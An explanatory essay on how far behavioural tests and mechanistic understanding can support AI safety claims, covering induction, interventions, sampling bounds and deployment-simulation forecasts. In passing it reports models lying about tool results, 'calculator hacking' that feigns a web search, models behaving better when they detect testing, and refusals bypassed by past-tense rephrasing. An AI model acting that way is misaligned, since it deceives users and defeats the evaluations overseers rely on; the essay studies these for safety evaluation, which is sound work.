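# Mechanistic and statistical generalisations about AI behaviour, and the safety claims each can support

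## What is the difference between a mechanistic and a statistical generalisation?

People who release an AI system, or decide whether to permit it, want to know how it will behave in cases nobody has tried. To predict this they need a generalisation, a claim that extends what was learned from examined cases to unexamined ones. A statistical generalisation extends an observed frequency. If the system behaved well in nearly every trial, it is expected to keep behaving well at about that rate. A mechanistic generalisation predicts behaviour from knowledge of what produces it. For example, an engineer can say that a lift will not fall if the cable snaps, because a brake grips the rails whenever the cable goes slack. The distinction comes from the philosophy of science and is older than AI. It matters for AI because developers can test today's systems far more easily than they can explain them.

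### Two models with the same test record

An imaginary energy company builds two chat models to answer customers' questions about their bills. It wants to prevent the models from disclosing customers' home addresses from its records. The engineers remove every address from model A's training data. They train model B on the same records with the addresses left in, and B learns to decline when somebody asks for one. But B also learns to complete database rows, so if a user pastes in the beginning of a row (an account number, a surname, a comma), B may fill in the address. The company asks each model the same 1,000 questions, all in ordinary sentences, and the two models give identical, harmless answers.

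The two models differ internally. Both are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetical steps. A network's *weights* are the numbers it applies to every input alike, and its *activations* are the numbers it computes along the way, which vary with the input. *Training* sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs come close to the desired ones. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) point out that programmers choose such things as the number of layers, but the structure that turns inputs into outputs emerges in training and often remains unknown. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) contrasts this with classical statistics, where a model is small and has only the structure that a statistician gives it. So the engineers of model B never programmed row-completion into it, and they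 could not find it in any line of code. They ran a *behavioural evaluation*, which tests only what a model outputs for given inputs.

A *safety claim* is a statement that, under stated conditions, a given AI system will not cause a stated harm, or will cause it only below a stated rate. Suppose the company claims that its model, used as a billing assistant, will disclose an address in fewer than one conversation in a million. Suppose also that one conversation in 50,000 contains the beginning of a database row, and that B completes such a row with the true address 30% of the time. B then discloses addresses in six conversations in a million (0.3 × 1/50,000). The claim is true of A and false of B, but about 98% of random samples of 1,000 conversations would contain no such row.

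A *statistical generalisation* projects a frequency or pattern seen in a sample onto cases outside the sample, without specifying what produces the pattern. The company makes one if it argues from no disclosures in 1,000 tests that there will be few or none in a year of use. Such a claim has the form "a proportion p of the cases in class R have outcome H". R is the *reference class*, the set of cases to which one takes the measured rate to apply. The test results do not determine which class this is, because the same 1,000 questions are all billing questions in full sentences, messages to a billing assistant, and pieces of text that somebody might type into a box. Model B's rate of disclosure is zero in the narrowest of these classes and above zero in the widest.

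A *mechanistic generalisation* is a claim about how a system will behave in new cases, based on the parts, operations and organisation that produce the behaviour. Model A can output an address from the records only if its weights hold the address or something in the conversation supplies it. The weights hold none of these addresses, and the company gives the model no access to its files, so no wording of the request will extract one. This conclusion covers database rows, verse and Welsh, though the tests contained none of them. In model B, the parts that learned the format of the records will continue any text that begins like a record, so an engineer who knew this could predict a disclosure that nobody had yet seen.

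Kästner and Crook describe a similar real case. CLIP is an image model trained to predict which text accompanied a picture on the internet. If somebody sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. They write that ordinary reliability testing would not have revealed this in advance. Researchers who studied the inside of the network found units that respond both to images and to written words, and anyone who knows about those units can easily explain the mistake and predict others like it. This is one favourable case, and it doesn't show how often studying a network's internals helps in this way.

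### Hume and Goodman on projecting a pattern

The difficulty with the company's thousand tests is an old one. In "Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding", a section of his *Enquiry* of 1748, Hume distinguished the "sensible qualities" of a thing from its "secret powers". We see the colour and consistency of bread, but not what makes it nourishing. Because bread with this appearance has nourished us, we conclude that other bread with the same appearance will too. Hume insisted that the past observation and the conclusion are different propositions, and that reasoning from one to the other requires a "medium", or connecting step, which he could not find.

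Why he could not is clearest in the reconstruction given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*. The connecting step would have to be a principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Pure reasoning cannot prove that principle, because there is no contradiction in supposing that the course of nature changes. Experience cannot support it either, because every argument from experience already presupposes it. The company's inference has the same gap:

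1. In all 1,000 tests, the model disclosed no address.
2. The next conversation resembles the tests in every respect that bears on disclosure.
3. Therefore, the model will disclose no address in the next conversation.

Premise 1 is true of both models. The conclusion can be false of B when the next conversation contains a database row. In that case premise 2 must be false, and we could not have learned this from premise 1. Hume anticipated this problem when he wrote that the secret nature of bodies may change "without any change in their sensible qualities". He did not think that people should therefore stop eating bread, and he wrote that in practice he was "quite satisfied in the point".

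The company needs only a high probability here, not certainty. If it draws its tests at random from the reference class, it can calculate a bound on the rate within that class. But to apply that bound to future conversations, it has to assume that they will come from the same class, which is a more manageable form of premise 2.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, the philosopher Stuart Glennan argued in 1996 that mechanisms are the "secret connexion" Hume was looking for between cause and effect. Hume probably wouldn't have been persuaded, because he held that we know only from experience what an intricate piece of machinery will do. We must still assume that its parts will keep working as they have. But even if mechanisms ultimately rest on regularities, it matters which regularities we have to assume. Trusting that a computer will keep multiplying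 correctly requires a much smaller assumption than trusting that the next customer will write like the last thousand.

Nelson Goodman, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), found a further problem. Even if the future resembles the past, we still have to say in which respects. Suppose a thing is "grue" if somebody examines it before a certain time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the second generalisation implies that any emerald not examined before t is blue. We can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* shows, someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would have to mention t to define "green".

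Goodman's own answer was that "green" is better entrenched than "grue", meaning that people have projected it onto new cases far more often. When two conflicting hypotheses fit past cases equally well, the one with the better-entrenched predicate overrides the other. Goodman calls a hypothesis projectible if some instances support it, none violates it, some cases remain unexamined, and every hypothesis that conflicts with it is overridden.

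The hypotheses "harmless on every input" and "harmless except on some database rows" both fit the 1,000 tests. Entrenchment presumably favours the first, simpler hypothesis, since hardly anyone has a history of projecting the second. But the simpler hypothesis is false for model B, and its rival contains nothing as contrived as "grue", since database rows are ordinary things for an energy company to have. According to the encyclopedia, Goodman described how people in fact choose their predicates and did not try to give an ultimate justification for the choice, so a safety claim needs a better basis than habit.

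### Mechanisms and interventions

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they are "productive of regular changes" between a set-up condition and an end state. Many philosophers still start from this definition. The paper's example is the signal between two nerve cells. One cell releases molecules, which diffuse across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the other cell and change its electrical state. The cells, molecules and receptors are the entities, and releasing, diffusing and binding are the activities. The organisation matters because the cells must be close enough for diffusion and the steps must happen in the right order. If someone writes the mechanism as A→B→C but cannot name the activity behind one of the arrows, the explanation has a gap there.

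These authors confined themselves to neurobiology and molecular biology and left open whether their account applies to other fields. Kästner and Crook extend it to AI. They recommend studying a complex network much as biologists study an organism, by breaking it into functional parts, locating them and manipulating them. They call this research *mechanistic interpretability*, and it explains a network's behaviour by its internal computations. In a network, the entities would be groups of weights and activations, and the activities would be operations such as copying a piece of text or suppressing an answer. Kästner and Crook argue that there are too many possible inputs to test them all, so people who want to anticipate novel cases need to know how the parts work together.

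The definition gives no way to distinguish a part that produces the behaviour from one that merely accompanies it. The standard tool for this is an intervention, which Woodward (2000) defines in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*. An intervention to test whether a variable X causes a variable Y is a process that changes X, affects Y only through X, if at all, and is uncorrelated with Y's other causes. Woodward illustrates this with a barometer. Falling air pressure causes both a low reading and a storm, so the reading predicts the storm. If we instead set the dial to a reading chosen by a random number generator and nail it in place, the reading no longer correlates with the weather.

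A generalisation is *invariant*, in Woodward's sense, if it continues to hold under at least some interventions on the variables it relates. Holding under changes in background conditions is not enough, since almost any generalisation does that. His example of an accidental generalisation is "All the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 are dimes". This would still have been true if Mars had been in a different position or China had had different leaders. But it would have been false if someone had put a penny into the pocket, because being in the pocket would not have turned the penny into a dime.

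The same check works on model B. Suppose the engineers find an activation that is high whenever B declines to give an address. The activation may help make B decline, or it may be like the barometer, a by-product of some other process that makes B decline. If they force the activation low, leave everything else alone and B still declines, the activation is a by-product, or at least B can decline without it. Running the 1,000 questions again on a different day or server, by contrast, is a change of the Mars and China sort, unless there is some reason to think the day or server matters.

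Invariance comes in degrees. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, describes how heating a gas at constant volume raises its pressure, but it breaks down at extremely high pressures, where forces between molecules become important. For an AI system, the relevant changes include those to the inputs, the conditions of use and the system itself. Woodward also separates invariance from scope, the number or variety of systems that a generalisation in fact describes. A law about one kind of spring has narrow scope, yet it may hold under many ways of stretching that spring. Likewise, a finding about model B alone could be highly invariant, while a pattern common to a hundred models might fail as soon as someone intervened on it.

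### Content, evidence and warrant

A generalisation has a content (what it states), evidence (the observations that support it) and a warrant (what justifies extending it to new cases). Sorting research by method, with all work on transcripts called statistical and all work inside the network called mechanistic, does not distinguish between these three.

The kind of evidence behind a claim does not determine whether the claim is mechanistic or statistical. In a drug trial, another of Woodward's examples, the experimenter gives the drug to one group, withholds it from another and counts recoveries. The evidence consists of frequencies, but the claim is causal, and it becomes mechanistic once the experimenter adds that the drug works by killing a certain bacterium. Conversely, engineers might train a probe, a simple classifier that reads some property from a network's activations, and report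 that when the probe fires, a disclosure follows nine times in ten. Their evidence comes from inside the model, but the claim is statistical because it predicts a frequency without specifying what produces it.

The forum post *trans humeanism the problem of induction revisited* proposes a scale of safety techniques that runs from purely inductive ones, such as evaluations, to purely deductive ones, such as formal methods. It puts mechanistic interpretability near the inductive end, which seems right as a description of how researchers reach their conclusions. Someone who identifies the parts of model B that complete rows has tested them on a sample of rows and generalised from it. A mechanistic claim may therefore rest on a sample as small as any used in a behavioural test.

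Woodward would resist drawing too sharp a line between the content of a causal claim and the evidence for it. When a referee objected that he confused finding out about causes with what causes are, he replied that for Y to change under an appropriate intervention on X simply *is* for X to cause Y. But the distinction still holds in the sense needed here, because the evidence comes only from interventions that people have performed, and a causal claim also covers those they haven't.

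People most often leave the warrant unstated. The company's statistical claim assumes that future conversations will have the same mix of inputs as the tested ones. That warrant is missing even if the test results are perfect, at 1,000 out of 1,000, because the company tested only full sentences and its customers will also type other things. The mechanistic claim about model A needs a different warrant: that the engineers removed every address, that no address can reach the output by another route, and that both of these stay true. If the company gives model A a tool for searching customer records a year later, the claim loses its warrant, even though the weights have not changed and every test result still stands.

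### Probabilistic mechanisms and perfect records

Mechanistic claims can be probabilistic. Machamer and colleagues require only that a mechanism, given the same conditions, run the same way "always or for the most part". This wording leaves room for chance, though they do not develop an account of it. Woodward likewise allows that a drug may make recovery more likely without guaranteeing it. At each step, a language model's network computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the program usually draws one at random using those probabilities. When model B completes a row with the true address three times in ten, the mechanism produces that rate, and an engineer who understood the mechanism could explain why it is 0.3 and what would raise or lower it.

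A statistical regularity can hold without exception in the data and still be accidental, as when every coin in a pocket happens to be a dime. Woodward takes another example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon: no man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, but the pills have nothing to do with it. If 400 of the company's test questions began with "please", then B disclosed nothing in any of those 400 conversations, but the word "please" may have been just as irrelevant.

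A generalisation can have exceptions and still explain things, as the ideal gas law does. Writing the exceptions into the generalisation helps little. Woodward considers someone who expects general relativity to fail at extremely small distances and so restates it as "above such-and-such a length, the equations hold". The new version may have no exceptions, but it doesn't describe what happens below that length. Similarly, a company that adds "for questions in full sentences" to its safety claim may well make the claim true of model B, but it learns nothing new about what B does with a database row.

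## How much can passing tests establish?

Suppose the energy company improves its test by drawing 1,000 conversations at random from real use, instead of writing 1,000 questions itself, and its model discloses no address in any of them. This is the best result testing can yield, and it supports a precise claim about the *harm rate*, the probability that one use of the system produces the harm. But that claim is far weaker than the one the company wants to make, which is "fewer than one in a million".

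### The rule of three

Call the harm rate p, and suppose that the n trials are independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't change the chance of harm in another. Each trial passes with probability 1 − p, and all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

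(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, which puts the 95% upper bound on the harm rate at about 3/n after n clean trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits it to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who asked in their title "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?"

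For the company's 1,000 conversations, the bound is 0.3%, or one in 333. AdvBench, a widely cited public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a model that passes all of them gets a bound of 0.57%, or one in 174. To lower the bound to one in a million, the company needs about three million conversations with no failures, or about 4.7 million if there is one failure.

The 95% means that a model above the bound would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that this model has a 95% chance of being below the bound. Model B, which completes database rows, discloses an address in six conversations per million, so it would pass 1,000 random conversations 99.4% of the time. In three million conversations it would disclose about 18 addresses, and the company would almost certainly catch the failure, even if nobody there had thought of database rows. Random sampling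 is useful because it finds failures in proportion to how often they happen, whatever causes them.

Rates this low matter. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model answering a million queries a day and failing once in a million will produce about one harmful output a day.

### Conditions on the trials

Kaur sets three conditions for inferring how a model will behave in use from its test results. *Statistical sufficiency* requires a sample large enough to distinguish a real difference from noise. *Distributional validity* requires the test inputs to represent those the model will receive in use. *Structural generalization* requires that the model pass because it has some lasting safety property, rather than because it has learned to refuse particular phrasings. For example, a model that refuses a request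 phrased in the present tense may comply when the same request is phrased in the past tense.

The rule of three concerns only the first condition. If the second does not hold, a clean result puts no upper limit on the harm rate in use. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, add that testers assume they have thought of every relevant threat and drawn out everything the model can do.

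The first condition is hard to meet because test prompts are rarely independent. Writers often paraphrase a few templates, and a model that refuses one paraphrase will probably refuse the next. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family (those sharing a template) and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the bound would rise from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

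Published results often omit the data needed for this correction. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. That implies a rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of bad responses among the 1,640, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which matters most to users.

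Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, uses a distinction from software engineering between debug testing, which looks for faults, and acceptance testing, which estimates how often the system will fail in use. Red-teaming, in which people attack a model to provoke harmful outputs, is usually debug testing. The number of successful attacks doesn't measure how often the model will cause harm in use, because faults differ enormously in how often ordinary use triggers them. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in about 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

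### How far a clean result should shift belief

An upper bound lets us rule out higher harm rates, but it doesn't measure how much more confident a clean result should make us. To measure that, Kaur compares the hypothesis that the harm rate has an elevated value p with the hypothesis that it has an acceptable value. Kaur mostly sets the acceptable value at p/2, because a halving is the improvement most often claimed in safety reports.

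The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the observed result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Multiplying our prior odds by this ratio gives the odds we should hold afterwards. For n clean trials it is

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

With p at 1% and n at 520, this ratio is 0.073. Someone who began with even odds should now think the acceptable rate is about 14 times as likely as the elevated one. Kaur measures such shifts in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds, and this shift is 3.78 bits. With p at 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, or 0.38 bits, and someone who began with even odds should still give the elevated rate a probability of 44%. We learn less from a clean result when the harm is rarer, because the result is then more likely under both hypotheses.

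Now suppose that exactly one of the 520 outputs is harmful. That output is twice as likely under the elevated rate, which contributes a factor of 2. The other 519 trials were clean, and they count towards the acceptable rate as before. The likelihood ratio is the product of the two:

2 × [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]⁵¹⁹

| Elevated rate p | Evidence from a clean result | Evidence from one harmful output | Rate favoured by one harmful output |
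|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.78 bits | 2.77 bits | acceptable |
| 0.5% | 1.88 bits | 0.88 bits | acceptable |
| 0.1% | 0.38 bits | 0.63 bits | elevated |
| 0.01% | 0.04 bits | 0.96 bits | elevated |

Kaur stresses that the clean result is stronger evidence than the single failure when p is above about 0.13%, and weaker evidence when p is below it. This corrects the view that benchmarks prove nothing, but the comparison is less dramatic than it sounds. When p is 1%, we would expect about five harmful outputs under one hypothesis and two or three under the other, so both results favour the acceptable rate, the clean result more strongly. When p is 0.1%, the clean result still favours the acceptable rate, but the single failure favours the other rate and is the stronger evidence.

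Kaur calls the most that one result can shift the odds, under a fixed budget, the *evidential ceiling*. For a benchmark, the ceiling on evidence of safety is what we would learn if every trial in the budget passed. Suppose the budget allows 100,000 trials, and the tester wants a result with no failures to at least halve the odds of the elevated rate, p. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is about −np/2, so np/2 must be at least ln 2, which means p must be at least 2 × 0.69/100,000, or about 1.4 in 100,000. If the elevated rate is lower than that, even 100,000 trials without a failure will not halve the odds.

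Neither the budget nor the halving is fixed. A developer who can run ten times as many trials lowers the limit tenfold. Halving the odds is also a lenient standard. If releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds are even, Kaur shows that a clean result must cut the odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts when p is 1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%. When p is one in a million, the same formula gives about 9.2 million.

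### Tests that discriminate

If harm occurs once in a thousand trials under one hypothesis and once in two thousand under the other, almost every trial will pass under both, so each pass provides only about 0.0007 bits of evidence to distinguish them.

A test provides more evidence when safe and unsafe models would usually give different results. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe is (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1), or one ninth, which is 3.17 bits of evidence for safety. An ordinary benchmark at a 0.1% rate needs about 4,400 clean prompts to provide the same amount. These percentages are illustrative, as Kaur did not measure a real campaign.

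Even if a red-team campaign usually succeeds against unsafe models, its failure may be weak evidence that a model is safe. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of safe models, its failure provides only 0.58 bits of evidence, and if it succeeds against both kinds equally often, its failure provides none. An expert who sends a hundred messages, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial, so the red team can't count each message as a separate trial.

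A thousand clean conversations from ordinary use shift the odds between models A and B by less than 0.01 bits. But if a tester pastes in the beginnings of ten rows of customer records, model A will disclose nothing, while B has only a 2.8% chance (0.7¹⁰) of disclosing nothing. A clean result therefore shifts the odds by about 5.1 bits in favour of A, and each clean row provides as much evidence as about 59,000 ordinary conversations. However, somebody has to think of trying rows, and the test shows whether the model can disclose an address, not how often it will do so in use. To learn that, the company must also know how often customers paste in rows.

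To learn how well a set of tests distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones, testers need to run it on models they already know to be one or the other, including at least one capable of the harm. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests detect the dangerous ones. Results from reference models will also overstate how well the tests work on a new model if that model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better as a result.

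### Results from aircraft software

Engineers faced the same problem decades ago, when computers began to fly aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a program allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A program that just meets this limit runs for an average of about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before it fails. Even if testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

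Butler and Finelli also asked whether a program's debugging record could reduce the testing time needed. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as programmers removed the first six bugs. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these rates implies that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing, even on the generous assumption that the trend holds that far beyond the data.

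Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They considered someone who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. For that person, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). When t equals t₀, this is one half, so a clean record gives only even odds of another clean period of the same length. If we count conversations instead of hours, the company's 1,000 clean conversations give it even odds of getting through the next 1,000 without a failure, and about one chance in a thousand of getting through the next million.

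A person can reach higher confidence by starting with a strong belief that the program is reliable, but then most of that confidence comes from the belief and not from the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours after testing for only a thousand must more or less believe in the million hours beforehand. A developer's good record doesn't justify such a strong belief. If a method has produced an adequate system in all n attempts, and we began with no opinion about the method, the probability that it will do so again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that still leaves a one in twelve chance of failure. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that better statistics would not solve the problem, because there is too little evidence.

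These results apply to language models because they depend only on the number of independent trials and the number of failures, not on what is inside the program. But trials can now be run faster. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a month, and that testers can run in a tenth of a second, would need only 16 days of testing to meet the one-in-a-billion target. A chat model resembles this system more than an autopilot does. A developer can run many copies at once and needn't wait for real customers to write, so three million short conversations may be expensive but don't take a century to run.

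Twenty years after writing their first paper, Littlewood and Strigini noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Doubts then shifted to whether the test set-up, and the procedure that decides what counts as a failure, could be trusted. Nobody can read three million conversations, so the company would have to use another program to judge them. If that program misses half of all disclosures, a clean result supports a bound twice as high. If it raises a false alarm once in 10,000 conversations, somebody must check about 300 transcripts by hand. Zhao adds that changes to a service's configuration can make earlier evidence less relevant, so a developer who updates the model every few weeks may never build up a long record for any one version.

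### Extrapolating from near misses

The calculations so far record each trial as a pass or a failure. But a language model draws its answers at random, so a prompt that gets a harmless answer once may still get a harmful one another time. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several models that developers had trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its single most likely answer to each. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

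Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these hidden differences to forecast failures that a test is too small to show. They define a prompt's *elicitation probability* as the chance that an answer to it exhibits the harmful behaviour. The forecast then has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability of every prompt in the test set.
2. Convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small values.
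3. Take the ten highest scores, and plot each against the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it to rarer prompts.

Suppose, for illustration, that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its earlier size. On the straight line, it shrinks to two thirds again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. So the worst prompt in 10,000 should have an exponent of about 2.7, or a probability of 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 an exponent of about 1.8, or 1.7%. A developer who had seen no failures would then expect some soon after release.

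Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a model wrote 100,000 prompts, so the researchers could make a forecast from a small part of the set and check it against the rest. In most of these experiments they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a network can compute without sampling. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, 72% were. The average error was about 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low and so understated the risk. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the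 time.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers and counted any that contained a key piece of the dangerous information. When no tested prompt had reached an elicitation probability of one half but a later one did, the forecast gave warning 75% of the time. Sampling every prompt hundreds of times takes a lot of compute. To reduce this, Angell and colleagues alter a model's activations to produce an unsafe version, sample from that version, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights.

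The method assumes that the prompts in the test and in use come from the same distribution, and that the line stays straight. Jones and colleagues support the second assumption with a theorem about extremes. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample tends towards one of three standard forms. The tail of one of these, the Gumbel distribution, becomes a straight line on their plot. They argue by analogy with other regularities in language models that elicitation scores should take this form, and many of their plots do look straight. But the straightness is an empirical finding about the prompts and models they examined. They checked it up to at most a thousand times the size of the test set, while a popular model receives billions of queries.

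*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) separates two ways the forecast can go wrong. The tail may bend, which can make the forecast too high or too low. Or the prompts in use may include a rare, dangerous kind that is missing from the test set by chance, even if both sets come from the same distribution. The line then describes only the common kinds, and the forecast may be far too low. When Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to toxic prompts from real users and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, the method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models tested.

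Model B has a tail of the second kind. A random test of 1,000 conversations will probably contain no database row, so the ten highest scores will all come from ordinary sentences. Those scores may fall on a perfectly straight line that predicts a negligible risk at any scale. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that a better forecasting method cannot fix this when a model's behaviour on ordinary inputs reveals little about how it handles unusual ones.

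They therefore propose training the model until forecasts from small samples are accurate. In a game where the model must guard a password, this training cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the model much less likely to reveal the password. But the training examples included the rare kinds of attack, and the researchers tested the trained model only on new examples of those same kinds.

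## When do rates measured before release hold afterwards?

A bound on the harm rate applies only to the reference class from which the tests were drawn. Nobody can sample a new model's conversations with users before its release, so developers have to test it on other inputs. Researchers call the difference between test inputs and the inputs a system receives in use *distribution shift*. If the shift is small, a measured rate should roughly hold after release, even if nobody knows what produces the behaviour. The best evidence that rates can hold in this way comes from OpenAI.

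### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a method they call deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
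3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. For each listed kind, count the share of replies that show it. This share is the forecast.
5. After release, count again in real conversations with the new model, and compare.

The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as lying about what a tool had returned. The researchers used another model, GPT-5 Thinking, to judge the replies. The data came from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, with users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The conversations covered four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), so there were three transitions between successive releases to forecast. The researchers left out business accounts,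 the coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file.

Williams and colleagues made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the outcomes could not have shaped the forecasts. However, the published figures are not quite predictions made before release.

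### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error of its forecasts as a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast that the rate of lying about tools would rise from GPT-5.2's 65 per 100,000 replies to 198, and the true figure was 207. It also forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something, but the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

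The researchers compared simulation with Challenging Prompts, a standard OpenAI test made of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. For kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next, simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

That large difference comes from only five of the thirteen cases, the ones where the published table shows one method succeeding and the other failing. Three were about extremism and two about violent crime. No model had failed any of the challenging prompts on extremism, so that test could only predict no change. Extremist replies were also rare in use, at most 4.6 in 100,000, so a few conversations could change the rate a lot. If we include the smaller changes, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

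Assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one takes less work than simulation, and for GPT-5.4 it scored slightly better on average. Williams and colleagues had registered the opposite hypothesis. Simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including 8 of the 11 whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, which OpenAI argues matter most. However, nobody knows before release which kinds those will be. A developer who sees a large forecast change has to decide whether to believe it, which is harder because simulation is occasionally off by a factor of 21.

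OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Model B's rate of six disclosures per million conversations is close to this limit. If the energy company replayed 200,000 old conversations, with one message from each, about four would contain a database row, and it would have a 30% chance of seeing no disclosure.

### Why the method needs no mechanism

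Let h be the opening of a conversation, and let q(h) be the probability that the new model misbehaves in its next reply. Then:

- the rate in use is the average of q(h) over the openings that occur after release;
- the forecast is the average of q(h) over the openings that occurred before it.

The same q appears in both lines. The forecast doesn't require an explanation of why q is high for some openings and low for others, because the new model itself writes the replies. Only the mix of openings comes from past data, so the main assumption is about users, and it is much weaker than the one the energy company needed when it wrote its own 1,000 questions.

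Because the openings are a random sample of real ones, the method can also find new kinds of failure. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI had no test for it. The researchers' automated audit found it when they later replayed older conversations with GPT-5.1. The audit found nothing new in real conversations with GPT-5.4, and the researchers infer from this that no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurs in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. The inference assumes that the audit catches every kind that appears at least ten times in the sample, and calculator hacking is the only real case that supports that assumption.

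### What makes the forecasts fail

A forecast can be wrong because the replay misestimates q or because the mix of openings changes. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. The model and the openings matched those in real use, so any difference in the rates had to come from the replay. Most of the largest errors came from the replay. With a perfect replay, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

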